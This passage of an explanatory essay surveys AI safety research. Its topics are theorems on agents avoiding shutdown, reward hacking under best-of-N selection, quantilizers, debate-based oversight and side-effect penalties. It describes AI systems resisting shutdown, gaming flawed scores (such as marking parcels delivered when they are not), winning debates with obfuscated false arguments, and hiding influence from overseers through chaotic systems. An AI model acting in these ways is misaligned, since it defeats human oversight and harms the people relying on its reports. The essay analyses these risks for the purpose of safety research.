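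So the argument still applies to a superhuman agent that makes mistakes. But the theorem only counts the settings that lead to power-seeking, and developers don't choose settings at random. Its standard for power-seeking is also low. A robot that chose one of its three outcomes at random would stay on two times out of three, and that wouldn't normally be called seeking power.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to narrow the count to goals that training could produce. It assumes that the agent learns a goal that fits its training rewards. Many goals fit equally well and differ only in how they reward states the agent never met. Suppose shutdown is one of these states, and a goal favours it. We can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state it never met, one that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training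 equally well but favours staying on, because the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, compared with 1 for a reward that comes only once.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports fears of catastrophe. Money helps most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Anyone arguing that AI threatens humanity has to show that it would want power so much that it would permanently disempower everyone to get it, which is a much stronger claim than that it would avoid shutdown.

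Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter it rather than go anywhere else. If we accept this, engineers could make most dangerous agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are worth about the same to it, then we can infer little about what an agent will choose from the number of states, and this applies to the original theorem too.

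This is a good objection to counting states. It is weaker against the informal argument, which requires only that the agent has an unfinished goal and understands that it can't achieve that goal once it is switched off.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim in a more general setting. Assuming an agent maximises expected utility and has a randomly chosen utility function, Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several senses. But without knowing the agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a port or a newspaper would give it more. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful if the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

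### Are utility maximisers possible?

Tarsney's assumption of a perfect maximiser is standard in this literature. The forum writer DragonGod argues in *Mechanistic Utility Maximisers are Infeasible* that no such agent can exist. DragonGod uses "mechanistic" maximiser to mean a system that actually computes the best action for some non-trivial goal in the real world, and claims that the laws of physics rule out a computer that could do this within the lifetime of the universe.

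DragonGod admits to not knowing physics and relying mainly on intuitions about exponential growth. The conclusion is still very plausible for broad goals, because planning is so hard even in small, fully described worlds. But it doesn't settle whether real agents, which combine learned rules of thumb with some planning, will behave more and more like maximisers of a simple utility function as they improve. DragonGod also raises this question, which matters more for risk.

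According to one popular argument, advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose someone has an apple, but prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. This person will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original apple and 3p less. An agent that obeys four rules of consistent preference never falls into such traps, and a theorem shows that it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. On this argument, advanced AI will be such an agent because developers will put a lot of work into making it competent.

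*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects every step of the argument. An agent can break one of the four rules, called continuity, without guaranteeing itself a loss. Such an agent may look foolish, since it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster and also a penny to avoid a risk of 0.01% or any smaller size.

Bales also doubts that competent agents must avoid these traps. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even when each member is consistent, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets. People usually exploit others through false information, better knowledge or threats, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Making an AI's preferences fully consistent would also take effort and computation that could instead improve its other abilities.

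Finally, we learn nothing from calling an AI a utility maximiser unless we know something about its goals. Even the fruit trader could be maximising utility, by valuing a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three.

Bales does not think intractability settles whether AI will maximise expected utility, though. An AI could use a coarse description of the world, approximate the best choice, or act like a maximiser only in situations it often meets. This leaves the weaker claim that competition and training may push AI some way towards maximising expected utility.

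### Is an approximate maximiser safer?

Approximation changes an agent's choices only when its errors are large compared with the differences in value between its options. Suppose an AI's estimates of how much its plans are worth are never off by more than 10 points. It might choose a plan worth 50 over one worth 65, but never over one worth more than 70, because an error of 10 in each estimate can offset a difference of at most 20. If resisting shutdown would raise the value of its best plan from 50 to 90, this AI will resist, just as a perfect maximiser would.

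An approximate maximiser is safer only if the harmful plan is barely better than the harmless ones, or so hard to find that the AI misses it. Real systems don't have a neat limit on their errors, as the blunders of Go programs show, so an approximate maximiser could also cause harm by mistake where a perfect one with the same goal would have acted harmlessly.

### Too much selection on a flawed goal

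A program can exploit a badly specified goal without being close to optimal. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions one that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It drove in a small circle and kept hitting the same boost, which earned more points than finishing the race.

Suppose a delivery firm's program invents plans at random, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. Of every 100 plans, 99 are honest. Their true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and their score equals their true value. The hundredth plan exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by marking parcels as delivered when they are still in the van. It scores 110, but its true value is −200 because the firm loses customers. Here is what happens on average as the program compares more plans:

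| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| 20 | 97.9 | 41.5 |
| 50 | 102.8 | −19.7 |
| 100 | 106.0 | −90.6 |

The score keeps rising as the program compares more plans, but the true value of the plan it picks peaks when it compares five. With 18 or more, the firm would do better to pick a plan at random. If there are millions of possible plans, a program that compares 20 of them is far from the optimum but already does harm.

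*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including *best-of-N*, which generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The size of the fall depends on the flaw. If the dishonest plans were worth 90 instead of −200, the average would fall only slightly, from a peak of about 95 towards 90.

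The effect of the flaw also depends on where it lies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompts. In a small exact example, the behaviour each method favours depends on which output has the wrong score. If only one plan in a million exploited the flaw, the firm's program would almost never find one among 20 plans, but a training process that gradually made such plans more common could still find them.

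Recent experiments show the same problem in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number of candidates grows, the selected one is more likely to have a predicted score that is too high. In one test condition, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time without selection and 48.7% when it always took the highest-scoring of 75 candidates. A rule that favours high scores but doesn't always take the highest raised this to 53.0%, but a version that favoured them only weakly lost most of the gain.

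Another remedy, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to lower the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical ones. If the firm's program took 40 points off each dishonest plan for being unusual, those plans would score 70, below the better honest ones. This works only if the flawed plans look unusual and the good ones don't, which is less likely when nobody has thought of the best plan before.

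### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* deliberately limits selection. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (the best tenth if *q* = 10%).

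A quantilizer therefore chooses any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as the original distribution does. The expected harm from side effects that the utility function leaves out is at most 1/*q* times as large as under the original distribution. Taylor proved that no other strategy achieves higher expected utility while keeping this limit.

In the delivery example, one plan in 100 is dishonest, and the score overstates its value by 310 points, which averages 3.1 points per plan. A 10% quantilizer can lose at most ten times that average, and it loses the full 31 points. A tenth of its choices are dishonest plans, and its average true value is 65.9. A 20% quantilizer averages 75.9, which is also higher than the best result in the table. But a 1% quantilizer chooses only dishonest plans, and its average true value is −200.

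*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering *q* may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It is also unclear how to choose *q* or where a trustworthy distribution would come from. And a quantilizer that designs new agents has no particular reason to make them quantilizers.

The guarantee also limits the quantilizer's ability. If people would take some brilliant action only once in a billion tries, a 10% quantilizer that imitates them will take it at most once in 100 million. It can outperform the typical person by consistently acting as well as people sometimes do, but it will rarely do anything that people would hardly ever do.

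Long tasks weaken the guarantee. Taylor showed that quantilizers can behave badly in repeated games. If an agent makes 20 successive decisions with *q* = 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10^20 times as likely as in the original distribution, and a limit that loose no longer protects anyone. The designer could quantilize over whole plans instead, but would then need a trustworthy distribution of them.

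Carey found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the part of the goal that the designer left out can make an action's true value much lower than its score, but not much higher. If that part can make the value much higher but only slightly lower, either taking the highest-scoring action or imitating people has a better guarantee. If it can raise or lower the value without limit, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks belong in this last group because their effects can spread widely.

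Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In all three, programs that maximised the flawed score did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers beat them. The strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 1%, did much better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop forwards, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

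A quantilizer's safety comes from starting with a distribution over plans in which seizing power is rare. Quantilizing doesn't automatically prevent power-seeking, since Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers a quantilizer that starts from all possible plans with equal probability.

### Oversight by debate

Another problem is how people could check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue for different answers while a human decides who wins. They hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than refuting a lie.

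"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle only problems in P when working alone. If one adviser supplies proofs, the judge can also settle problems in NP. If two optimal debaters argue in front of the judge, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

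Suppose we want to know whether White can force a win in a board game within 40 moves, counting both players' moves. With 30 legal moves in each position, the game can go about 10^59 ways, far too many to check. In a debate, one AI claims that White can force a win and plays White, while the other plays Black. The judge only has to watch one game and see whether White wins in that time. If White has a forced win, an optimal White player will win whatever Black does, and if not, an optimal Black player will prevent it.

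This result needs optimal debaters. The honest side must find a winning move every time, and finding one can be PSPACE-hard. If both debaters are superhuman but not optimal, the outcome may depend on who debates better rather than who is right. Making both debaters more skilled doesn't necessarily help, because the dishonest one improves too.

### Arguments too long to check

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win, which they called the *obfuscated arguments* problem. The dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can't point to the faulty step.

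Take a number that is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater splits that half in two again. It would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach the factor. (The judge could run the quick test too, but most disputed questions have no such shortcut.)

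*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2023), reduces the computation the honest side needs. Suppose the right answer comes from a procedure with a million steps, some of which may require human judgement. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other runs the same procedure and points to the first step that looks wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's computation grows only polynomially with the length of the procedure, even if its opponent can use exponentially more. But the honest debater must have a procedure it can carry out step by step, and an AI that reaches its answer through trained intuition may not have one.

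*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses the case in which nobody can find the faulty step. One AI, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't need to know where the mistake is, as long as the prover can't show that its probabilities are wrong. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

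The guarantee applies only to arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates barely affect the conclusion. An argument in which a thousand independent steps must all be true is not stable. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them are true is 37%, and raising each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point makes the conclusion certain. The protocol therefore needs arguments with enough independent support, and it is still unclear how many important questions have such arguments.

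Experiments suggest that debate can help even when the debaters are far from optimal. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues (2024) let language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote the story, so the truth was easier to demonstrate than in a long technical argument.

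### Side effects and chaotic hurricanes

Some researchers want to limit an AI's influence by penalising it for changing the world more than its task requires. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not knock over a vase. To set the penalty, the designers need to measure how different the world is from what it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

The *chaotic hurricanes* test case shows why this is difficult. The atmosphere is chaotic, so anything the robot does will change where hurricanes strike much later. Suppose there are 12 hurricanes next year and the penalty is one point for each that follows a different path. The penalty is zero if the robot does nothing and about 12 if it does anything else, whether it carries the box carefully or smashes the vase. The robot would have a reason never to move, or even to try to control the weather so that the hurricanes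 follow their original paths.

Comparing probabilities solves this problem. If a city has a 10% chance of a hurricane whether or not the robot moves, moving carries no penalty. But suppose a far more capable AI could work out which small movement would send a hurricane to the city. The AI's estimate of the probability would rise from 10% to nearly 100% with that movement, while people watching would still estimate 10%, because the movement looks like any other. A penalty based on human predictions would not apply to this attack, so the penalty would have to use the AI's own predictions, which the designers may not be able to read or trust.

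As with the driver's lottery ticket, no agent could carry out this attack months ahead. The attack is more realistic over a few days, or if the AI can keep correcting the weather as it develops. In 2026, researchers used a computer model to look for small changes in the starting weather that would have made Hurricane Fiona much worse. Some gave it a path like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. But the model was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and nobody knows how to make such changes in the real atmosphere.

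The problem does not depend on the hurricane example. An AI that understands markets or computer networks better than its overseers could also cause large effects through actions that look harmless to them. It would only need to predict these systems better than people do.

### Where the arguments stand

The table lists what each argument requires of the AI, and how well it holds up at present.

| Argument | Capability needed | Present standing |
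|---|---|---|
| Most optimal policies avoid shutdown | Perfect decisions in a finite, fully visible world | Proved, but weak evidence about trained systems |
| Imperfect agents also tend to avoid shutdown | Enough skill to reach many different outcomes | Proved as a count of possible settings; Thorstad disputes what it predicts |
| Advanced AI will maximise expected utility | Perfect decisions if taken literally | Very doubtful; some pressure towards approximate maximisation is plausible |
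| Strong selection on a flawed goal does harm | Enough search to find the flaw | Observed in language models and robot control |
| Quantilizers limit the harm | No optimality, but a safe distribution of actions to start from | Proved for single decisions; weak for long tasks |
| Debate lets a limited judge settle PSPACE problems | Optimal debaters | Proved; obfuscated arguments can defeat real debaters |
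| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater that can carry out the whole procedure | Proved for answers with an explicit procedure |
| Prover-estimator debate | An honest debater about as capable as its opponent | Proved for stable arguments |
| An AI could hide its influence in chaotic hurricanes | Impossible predictions months ahead; better predictions than people's for similar tricks elsewhere | Far-fetched for hurricanes; the general problem is unsolved |
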